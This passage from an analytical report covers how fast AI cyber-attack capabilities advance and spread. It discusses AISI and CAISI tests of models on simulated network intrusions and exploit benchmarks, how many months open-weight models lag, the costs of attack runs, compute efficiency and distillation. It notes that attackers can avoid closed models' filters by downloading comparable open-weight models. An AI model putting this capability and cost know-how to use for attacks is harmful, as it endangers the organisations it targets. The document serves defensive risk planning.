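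Fitting METR's kind of curve to those two bands gives a 50% horizon that rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October. It doubles every five months, only a little slower than on METR's tasks. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Two bands are very little to fit a curve to, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. The agents now succeed at many more long tasks but still fail at a fair number of short ones, which may be why observers of the same company can disagree about whether progress is fast.

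Horizons are much shorter for real work than on benchmarks. Naam puts the 80% horizon for real work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous or impossible requests. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times its tasks using contractors who are new to each one, and a specialist who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. The rest of the gap is a reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of attack that a model could carry out against a real company.

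### AISI's revisions for cyber tasks

AISI measures cyber skills directly, using a narrow suite of tasks that require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems. It timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relies on experts' estimates of the time needed for the rest. AISI allows each attempt 2.5 million tokens and focuses on the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, it estimates that length to be 16 minutes of an expert's time.

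In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, at both 50% and 80% success rates. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks 50% of the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024.

By February 2026 AISI had cut its estimate to 4.7 months. AISI measured the new figure from late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, so the starting date may account for some of the change. Leaving out each model in turn gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the result did not depend heavily on any one model.

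AISI reported in May that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had then exceeded both trends by a wide margin. Starting from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes at its release in September 2025, a doubling every eight months would have given just under half an hour by April 2026, and a doubling every 4.7 months about 40 minutes. These figures are rough because Sonnet 4.5 may not have been exactly on the trend line. Mythos Preview completed all six of the suite's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

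Six tasks are very few, and AISI has human times for only some of them. The longest takes 12 hours, so the suite cannot show where these models begin to fail. AISI says it is unclear whether these models represent an isolated jump or a new, faster trend. Marcus had suggested that METR's tasks still left plenty of headroom if the bar was 80% success instead of 50%. He was right about METR's suite, where Naam gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours, but AISI's suite already used the 80% standard and had no headroom left.

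The token limit, by contrast, means that AISI's figures understate what an attacker could get from the same model by spending more. At the list prices for GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.5 million tokens cost only about $28. AISI keeps the limit so that it can compare models over time, and because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon.

### The 32-step network attack

Real intrusions involve many steps that depend on one another. AISI tests whether models can carry out such attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Its range "The Last Ones" imitates a 32-step attack on a small corporate network, starting after the attacker has got in. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish all 32, which it did in three of ten attempts.

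AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the range in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be luck, since a true success rate of 45% would be consistent with both results. The newer Mythos Preview also solved AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, and no model had solved it before. That is better evidence of an improvement. Because the improvement came from an update to an existing model, a planner who watches only for new model names would have missed it.

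The token budget probably still limited performance on the ranges. AISI expects models to do better with more than 100 million tokens, especially recent models, which gain most from a higher limit.

However, nobody defends these networks, so a model can act conspicuously, repeat failed steps and take as long as its budget allows without being locked out. Witkin's complaint that METR's tasks rarely punish mistakes applies even more strongly here, because a single mistake on a monitored network can end an attack. The completions show that a model can plan and carry out a long intrusion on an unmonitored network. AISI does not claim to know how the results would translate to defended networks, and is adding active defences to its ranges to find out.

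## How many months open-weight models lag

AISI's range results describe closed models. An attacker whom their safeguards stop has to wait for an open-weight model that does equally well. Researchers estimate the wait by looking back at earlier releases. They test an open-weight model, find the first closed model that reached the same score, and subtract one release date from the other:

lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the first closed model with the same score or better.

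Estimates of how far open-weight models lag in 2026 range from four to ten months, largely because they use different tests and different standards for how close two scores must be to count as the same.

### AISI's test of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro

The most detailed estimate for cyber skills comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. Its main subject is GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released on 5 February, a lag of 4.3 months. On the longer cyber ranges, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, a lag of 6.7 months. AISI therefore reports a lag of 4 to 7 months. In internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, it had measured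 a lag of 6 to 10 months.

The narrow suite has 96 tasks, of which AISI used 70 to allow comparison with older results. Of those 70, 18 suit people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit apprentices, 19 suit practitioners and eight suit experts with ten or more years in the field. Each model had five attempts at every task, with AISI's usual limit of 2.5 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched the February models at all four levels of difficulty, although the expert comparison is rough because it uses only eight tasks. A low token limit could have hidden a difference between the models, so AISI also ran all 96 tasks with 50 million tokens each. The open-weight models still matched the same closed ones.

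Each model also had ten runs on "The Last Ones", the simulated company network. AISI estimates the whole attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, then stalled. It is unclear from the results whether the model lacked the security skill for the next step or could not sustain such a long plan. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges.

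Five months after Opus 4.5 was released, DeepSeek V4 Pro matched it on the narrow tasks. On "The Last Ones" it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not led the field in cyber skills even when new, so DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged the frontier by more than seven months on that range. The 4-to-7-month figure describes GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model AISI had tested. The best model is the one that matters for a security assumption because attackers can choose which model to download.

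The open-weight models were also cheaper to run.

| Test | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One range run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.6: $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 |
| One range run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5: $85 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $1.19 |
| One narrow task | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| One narrow task | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $0.28 |

AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices, although it ran the open-weight models through other companies. The narrow-task figures cover only tasks that both models solved every time, so they leave out harder tasks, on which a weaker model may need many attempts. A range run with Opus 4.6 works out at $0.85 per million tokens, far below the model's combined list price of $10. This is probably because an agent mostly resends earlier text, which developers bill at a reduced rate.

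With $1,000, the budget of an amateur on RAND's scale, an attacker could pay for 11 range runs with Opus 4.6, 21 with GLM-5.2 or 840 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek V4 Pro is poor at long attacks and most of its failures would probably be alike, so the 840 runs are less of a threat than their number suggests. Still, an attacker who waits several months for a comparable open-weight model pays less and avoids safeguards.

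### CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests AI models for the US government. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used different cyber tests from AISI's and also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6, which again makes the lag 4.3 months. It found GLM-5.2 similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released on 11 December 2025, for a lag of 6.1 months. SaferAI, a non-profit, placed GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

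To compare models across benchmarks, CAISI uses a simpler relative of the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index:

probability that model *i* solves task *j* = *σ*(*θ*_*i* − *δ*_*j*),

where *θ* is the model's ability and *δ* is the task's difficulty. CAISI leaves out *α*, Epoch's sharpness term, because the simpler version predicts results well.

Moonshot offered the next model, Kimi K3, as a service on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. It later published them under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model before the weights were published, and Moonshot's hosting limited them to a few tests. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a score of 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. ExploitBench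 tests whether models can build exploits for 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A CAISI report two weeks earlier scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the same benchmark, so a difference of two or three points between reports means little.

On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5. The institutes did not convert these results into months, but the lag can be estimated by comparing Kimi K3 with Opus 4.6, which had averaged 16 steps. Kimi K3 matched it 5.3 months later, or 5.7 months counting to the date Moonshot promised to release the weights.

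The same model's lag is very different when measured at other thresholds. Kimi K3 finished the whole range in one of its ten runs. The first closed model to do so was Claude Mythos Preview, in April, so by that standard the lag was about three months. UK AISI and CAISI also counted the ExploitBench tasks on which a model's exploit could run any code the attacker liked, which is the most serious outcome. The leading closed models did this on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks and Kimi K3 did it on none, so it had not caught up on this measure. A planner should therefore use the threshold at which the attack in question starts to work, and average scores may be a poor guide to that.

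### Why 8 points is not four months

In 2024, open-weight models still sometimes lagged by more than a year in general ability. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release. Two months later, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was about a month old, and the gap stayed closed until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months.

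Epoch AI repeated the analysis for 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found an average lag of four months. It also found that the best open-weight model scored 8 ECI points below the best closed one on average. These results seem inconsistent. The best models have gained about 15 points a year since 2024, and at that rate 8 points take

8 / 15 × 12 = 6.4 months.

The difference comes from what Epoch counts as catching up. ECI scores are uncertain because each rests on a limited number of benchmark results, so Epoch repeatedly draws random samples from its results and recalculates every model's score (a method called bootstrapping). If an open-weight model scores higher than a closed model that once held the record in at least 5% of the samples, Epoch treats it as having plausibly caught up with that model. For each day, Epoch then finds the last date on which the record-holder was a model that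 the best open-weight model had plausibly matched. The lag for that day is the time since that date, and the four months is the average over all the days.

Epoch's data for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, show how much the rule matters. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, 18 November 2025). Going by the scores alone, the closed frontier passed Kimi's level in November, and the lag was 153 days, or five months. Now suppose that Kimi K2.6 beats GPT-5.2 (153.7) in 5% of the samples but falls short of 5% against Opus 4.6 (155.3). The frontier would then have passed it only when Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026, and the lag would be 74 days.

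Epoch AI reports that its average lag would rise from four months to six if it required the open-weight model to have the higher score, which is close to the 6.4 months from the simple division. The small difference is unsurprising because the frontier moves in jumps and 15 points a year is an approximation. At 15 points a year, a four-month lag equals 5 points, so the 5% rule accounts for about 3 of the 8 points.

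Noisier scores make the lag look shorter, because an uncertain score is harder to distinguish from a better one. Four months is therefore a reasonable figure for a cautious planner who wants to know how early open-weight models might have caught up. Six months is the better central estimate for general ability, and it agrees with CAISI's result for GLM-5.2.

Epoch's daily average also differs from AISI's method, which measures the lag on the day a new open-weight model comes out. The lag then grows until a better open-weight model is released. For example, Kimi K2.6's lag of five months would have grown to 6.3 months by 28 May if no better open-weight model had appeared. AISI's method is closer to what a defender needs, because it measures how long only closed models had a particular level of ability.

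### Biases in both directions

A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found that open-weight models took roughly 4 to 6 months to reach scores closed models had already reached on public benchmarks, and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train their models on a public benchmark's questions or similar ones, which is harder with private benchmarks because their owners withhold the questions. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively for public benchmarks, and says its own estimate of the lag may be too low as a result.

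CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 fit this explanation, but only in part.

| Benchmark | Public? | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Yes | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100.0% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| ExploitBench (exploits) | Yes | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% |
| PortBench (software) | No | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |

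PortBench, which asks models to rewrite programs in another programming language, is the only private test here, and GLM-5.2 did much worse on it than GPT-5.5. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on CAISI's own software test it scored significantly below even the older Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 also trailed badly on ExploitBench, which is public, so difficulty must explain some of the pattern. All three models score above 90% on the science and mathematics tests, which leaves little room for a gap.

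The contrast is sharper for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model. At its launch in August 2026, it had scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That result alone suggests no lag, but in October Epoch AI combined several cyber benchmarks into one index and found the model six to seven months behind the closed frontier.

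Private benchmarks can instead make open-weight models look weaker than they are. Benchmark owners often run these models through an outside hosting company rather than the developer to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower the score. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and reproduced two of the scores Z.ai had published, so poor hosting is unlikely to explain the model's weak PortBench result.

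Testers may also fail to find the prompts, tools and token budget with which an open-weight model performs best, a task known as elicitation. AISI made no special effort at elicitation and thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models. In CAISI's mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had recommended. The token limit also affects scores, and AISI has found that raising it changes how fast the frontier appears to move. An attacker with a particular target has more reason than a tester to spend weeks on prompts, tools and further training.

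CAISI tested the capabilities of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without the developers' filters. This is the right way to find out what a model can do, but an attacker who buys access gets the filtered version. A closed model might be able to build an exploit in February, but if its filters block that use, the attacker might not get the ability until an open-weight model has it in June.

Open-weight developers are several months further behind if the lag is measured from the end of a frontier model's training instead of its release. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) note in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. They estimate that 114 days passed between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Fable 5, assuming that training finished in mid-February. The extra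 months do little for most defenders, who cannot use an unreleased model to find their own weaknesses. Preparation time starts when defenders get access, which for vetted partners may be earlier than the public release.

Public benchmarks seem to introduce the largest of these biases, at up to about four months. AISI describes its underestimate as slight. A four-month estimate of the general lag is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. This applies less to AISI's cyber estimate, which does not rely on public benchmarks.

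### Whether the lag is shrinking

| Estimate | Ability | Models or period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI, 5% rule | General | January to May 2026 | 4 |
| Epoch AI, scores alone | General | January to May 2026 | 6 |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6.1 |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | General, public tests | 2026 | 4–6 |
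| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | General, private tests | 2026 | 8–10 |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | About 7 |
| AISI | Cyber | January to September 2025 | 6–10 |
| AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4–7 |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4.3 |
| Epoch AI | Cyber | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 |

Cloutier and colleagues argue that the general lag is shrinking quickly. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model of each. That time roughly halved from each era to the next. Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-3.5 Turbo after almost 17 months, an updated DeepSeek-R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 8.5 months, and Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

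Three points are weak evidence of a trend, and two of these are doubtful. According to Epoch, DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4, a stronger model than GPT-3.5 Turbo, two months before Llama 3.1 405B came out. The last point depends on choosing Opus 4.5 as the start of the current era. GPT-5.2 scored higher on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues used, and an open-weight model took six months to pass it. Cloutier and colleagues also acknowledge the limits of their scores, which put Kimi K3 above Fable 5, although SemiAnalysis still prefers Fable 5 for daily work.

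The other evidence suggests that the general lag fell sharply up to early 2025 and has not fallen since. Epoch's average rose from 3.5 to 4 months, but the increase is well within the margin of error, and the two analyses cover periods of very different length and average the gaps differently. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has since grown on both public and private tests. It would be safest to treat the general lag as flat.

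The evidence that the lag has shrunk is better for cyber. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, was only modestly better at cyber tasks than the older DeepSeek V3.1. Seven months later, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February. Over roughly the same period, AISI's estimate of the cyber lag fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months, and AISI used the same 70 tasks to allow such comparisons. However, the two ranges overlap, and the later one is based on two models. Epoch's figure of six to seven months in October also does not suggest that the decline continued, though its index uses different tests from AISI's. The cyber lag probably fell by two or three months between 2025 and mid-2026, which brought it close to the lag for general ability. About six months is a fair estimate for late 2026.

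A six-month lag can now mean a larger difference in ability than it used to, because frontier models are improving faster. If time horizons double every four months, a closed model can handle tasks about 2.8 times as long (2^(6/4)) as an open-weight model six months behind can. If they doubled every seven months, the ratio would be about 1.8.

All these estimates also cover only levels of ability that open-weight models have already reached, because the lag can't be measured until they catch up. AISI tested GLM-5.2 after Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made unusually large gains in April, and it warned that its estimate of 4 to 7 months did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those gains.

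## How a capability reaches developers with less money

Open-weight models have caught up in the past partly because training a model to a given standard keeps getting cheaper, so developers with modest budgets can eventually afford what only the richest could at first. They can also take shortcuts by training on a rival's outputs, copying its methods, hiring its staff or stealing its weights.

### The access effect and the performance effect

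Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the effect of cheaper training with a simple model. A developer spends *i* dollars on computing. The price of hardware determines how many operations *b* the money buys, and the quality of the algorithms determines what performance *p* those operations produce:

*b* = *f*_h(*i*) and *p* = *f*_a(*b*), so *p* = *f*_a(*f*_h(*i*)) = *f*_c(*i*).

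The combined function *f*_c, called compute efficiency, improves when chips get cheaper or algorithms get better. For example, training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Greater efficiency has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, so the richest developers also move further ahead.

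Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. At first, none of them can train a model with "Capability X". Efficiency then improves enough for the large investor to train one, later for the company, and eventually for the individual. By that time the large investor's models can do much more than X. The individual never catches up with the frontier, but could still carry out an attack if X is enough for one.

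Defenders might still benefit from the large investor's lead, because a better model could find software flaws before attackers with weaker models exploit them. However, Pilz and colleagues warn that the lead may not help where attack is inherently easier than defence. For instance, even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

This model of how capabilities spread predicts who gets a capability first better than it predicts when. In it, performance means a direct measure, such as a language model's error in predicting the next word, which improves smoothly with investment. But what people can do with an AI system may change abruptly, so a small gain in efficiency could take a developer from no useful exploits to several.

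The large investor's lead also shrinks where better performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and later developers could match them because there was little room left to improve. Similarly, if a cheap model can already break into a badly maintained system reliably, a better model may add little against that system.

Large investors are not always the first to develop a capability. Training AlphaFold took about 10^20 operations, a thousandth of what OpenAI's GPT-3 took in the same year. A small developer could afford to pioneer a specialised model of that size.

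### How long a smaller budget takes to catch up

Pilz and colleagues do not put a rate on the access effect, but it is easy to add one. If efficiency grows by a factor *g* a year, a capability that first cost *C* to train costs *C*/*g*^*t* after *t* years. A developer with budget *B* can afford it once that cost has fallen to *B*, which takes

*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(*g*) years.

Published estimates of *g* vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) puts it at about 3, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts it at about 6. Both papers come largely from Epoch AI. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, puts it at either 16 or 60, depending on how one averages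 the results.

The table applies these rates to a capability that first cost $100 million.

| Estimate | *g* | Wait with $1 million | Wait with $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 4.2 years | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 1.7 years | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 1.1 years | 7 months |

GPT-4, released in March 2023, reportedly cost up to $100 million to train. A developer with $1 million could have trained an equally capable model in spring 2024 at the fastest rate, or could do so in spring 2027 at the slowest.

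These rates cover only the number of operations, not the falling price of hardware. Pilz and colleagues report that machine-learning chips doubled their performance per dollar about every two years. Including that improvement multiplies each *g* by 1.4. For a developer with $1 million, the longest wait then falls from 4.2 years to 3.2, and the shortest hardly changes.

The cost of experiments, however, lengthens the wait, because a developer has to find out what works before it starts the final training run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai), use much more computing for experiments than for final runs. A developer with $1 million in total would therefore have far less than that for the final run. Each time the run's budget halves, the wait grows by about seven and a half months at the slowest rate and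 two months at the fastest.

### Why the estimates run from 3 to 60

The three studies measure somewhat different things. In 2024, Ho and colleagues fitted an equation to over 200 test results from language models published between 2012 and 2023. The equation relates a model's prediction error to its size, the amount of training data and the date. The computing needed for a given error halved about every eight months. The 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a *g* between 1.8 and 5.3. The estimate covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out the later training that produced reasoning models.

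Two other estimates are close to 3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites a guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a figure of about 3 from Gundlach and colleagues. Gundlach and colleagues derived their figure from the falling price of using models, so it is not direct evidence about the cost of training them.

The 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues uses an early version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and assumes that

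*C*_*m* = *k* · log(*F*_*m*) + *b*,

where *C*_*m* is a model's capability score, *F*_*m* is its training compute, *k* is the gain in capability from extra compute and *b* is the quality of its algorithms. They estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family share a training recipe and differ mainly in scale. The average *k* was 0.168, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the best models, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell by a factor of

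exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6 a year.

A small change in *k* has a large effect because *k* is in the exponent's denominator. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4, and Llama 3.1 gives 20. The full range is 1 to 50, so the estimate of 6 is much less precise than it looks.

The MIRI researcher used a more direct method. For each score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the researcher took the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a trend line through them. The median fall in the training compute needed was 16-fold per year. The weighted average was 57-fold, which the researcher rounded to 60.

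Only a few models define each line, so one unusual model can distort it. At one score, the required compute appeared to fall 30,000-fold a year. The first model on that line, xAI's Grok 3, used an enormous amount of compute, and a model that used far less matched it about a week later. When the researcher left out Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, another very large model, in the discussion below the post, the weighted average fell to 44 but the median stayed at 16, so the median looks more trustworthy.

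The researcher also compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance would fall about 40-fold a year, though this estimate comes from a single pair of models.

The researcher's own estimate is 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. One critic called the method unreliable but, when asked for a forecast, predicted a roughly 13-fold fall over the next year for one particular score. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* describes the two predictions as quite similar, although the critic thought this measure would overstate true progress.

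Much of the difference between 6 and 16 probably comes from distillation. The MIRI estimate includes it, but the main estimate in the 2025 paper excludes it because Ho and colleagues wanted to know what compute alone contributes to a model. Including distillation makes more sense for studying how a capability spreads, because followers do use other developers' models. But the higher estimates probably overrate recent models. Developers increasingly tune models for the benchmarks in the index, and reasoning models use more computing for each answer, so higher running costs offset some of the saving in training.

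Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and says the guess might change from day to day. Ten is a reasonable central figure, and it means a developer with $1 million would wait two years.

The newsletter also gives a reason to doubt that better algorithms explain most of the improvement. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so a tenfold efficiency gain each year would imply a millionfold gain between two fairly similar designs. Better training data probably accounts for a large part of the improvement.

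Another part may depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. Epoch AI reports that the Transformer's advantage grew from 6.3-fold at 10^15 operations to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. If the advantage keeps growing with scale, the richest developers gain most from the same discovery, and the access effect is weaker than a single *g* for everybody implies. But the paper extrapolates to 10^23 operations from experiments that used at most 10^18.

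### Why open-weight models arrive sooner

A developer with $1 million would wait over a year even in the shortest case in the table. The best open-weight models are only about six months behind closed ones, mainly because the developers of open-weight models have much more than $1 million. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, which is a large gap but far smaller than a hundredfold one.

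Efficiency gains alone still would not close a tenfold gap in six months. In that time they cover a gap of √*g*, which is 1.7-fold at the slowest rate, 2.4-fold if *g* is 6, and 7.7-fold at the fastest. If *g* is 6, a gap of about fourfold remains. Distillation could plausibly close the rest, since Epoch AI guesses that it reduces the compute needed several-fold. MIRI's rates already include this saving, so it should not be added to them. This calculation is rough because a company's total spending on compute is not the cost of one model.

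The formula may also explain why the lag has stayed fairly flat. If leaders and followers increase their budgets at the same rate, *C*/*B* and the wait both stay the same. If leaders doubled their spending every two years while followers' budgets stayed the same, the wait would grow by about 2.3 months a year at a *g* of 6. Epoch AI tentatively thinks the overall gap in compute has not changed much, which is consistent with a flat lag.

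The results for $1 million show how long a small developer would have to wait if nobody richer published weights. At present, that developer can download a model. If the well-funded open-weight developers all stopped publishing, the wait would grow from months to between one and four years. It would be shorter if somebody with $10 million trained a model and published it.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. Strictly, the term refers to training on the probabilities the stronger model assigns to every possible output, but people now also use it for training on the final text, which is usually all that outsiders see.

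Distillation passes on much of the stronger model's ability to answer questions and reason through problems. DeepSeek used its R1 model to train several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI lists the results. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (mathematics) | MATH (mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
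| Distilled Qwen, largest | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest distilled model kept most of R1's score on the easier mathematics test but less than half of it on the science test. Distillation is therefore limited when the smaller model can't store much of the larger model's knowledge. Distilled models also tend to do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts.

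The compute that distillation saves across a broad range of abilities is hard to estimate. Olmo 3, an open-weight model, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers also used other techniques, so sixfold is an upper limit on what distillation contributed. Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably narrows a tenfold gap by a factor of several but does not close it. DistilBERT, an older and more specialised case, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with 3% of the training compute.

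The savings can be much larger for a single narrow ability. On the MATH benchmark, distillation cut the pre-training compute required by several orders of magnitude. Security planners should therefore not assume that a developer must match a frontier model at everything before matching it at building exploits. It is not known whether exploit-building is as easy to distil as mathematics, since it relies on long sequences of actions, not just single answers.

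By April 2026, Anthropic had accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission. According to company figures reported in The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities*, MiniMax had over 13 million exchanges with Claude, Moonshot more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek more than 150,000, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in all. That month, the White House accused China in a memorandum of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to extract American models' capabilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had by then begun sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

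The number of exchanges gives a rough idea of how much they could have contributed. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher cited by Epoch AI, suggests about 10,000 tokens per exchange. At that rate, MiniMax would have collected some 130 billion tokens, Moonshot 34 billion and DeepSeek 1.5 billion. DeepSeek used around 4 billion tokens to distil R1 into the Qwen models. MiniMax and Moonshot would therefore have had more than enough for a meaningful improvement. DeepSeek would have had less than half of what it used for the Qwen models, though a small, well-chosen set of answers could still be useful.

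The counts come from Anthropic, which competes with all three companies, and they do not show what a developer did with the exchanges. Epoch AI has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's own models may have trained on data from DeepSeek's models. Analysts look for signs of such training in the words and phrases a model uses unusually often. Judging by these, DeepSeek seems to have switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini, but Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this method.

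Anthropic's figures are not enough to support The Next Web's claim that Chinese developers are distilling the abilities that let Claude Mythos Preview find thousands of software flaws. The figures concern Claude in general, and the reported topics include logic, coding and computer vision but not finding vulnerabilities. Only vetted partners could use Mythos Preview, so an outsider would have needed access through one of them to collect its answers. Z.ai, whose GLM models matched earlier closed models on cyber tasks, was not among the three companies that Anthropic named. Distillation may have contributed to the spread of cyber skills, but Anthropic's accusations do not establish that it did.

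### Published methods and staff who move

A developer can also copy a rival's published training method. The paper describes the design and sometimes the reasons for it, but the developer still has to obtain the training data and computing power, and do much of the trial and error needed to make the method work.

Even a partial description of a model can be enough for others to build a similar one. In late 2020, Google DeepMind showed the results of its protein model AlphaFold 2 but revealed only an outline of the design. A small academic team built a similar model, RoseTTAFold, within about seven months. It scored 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%, and used perhaps half the compute. Developers also benefit from knowing that something is possible, because they then put effort into an approach they might otherwise have ignored.

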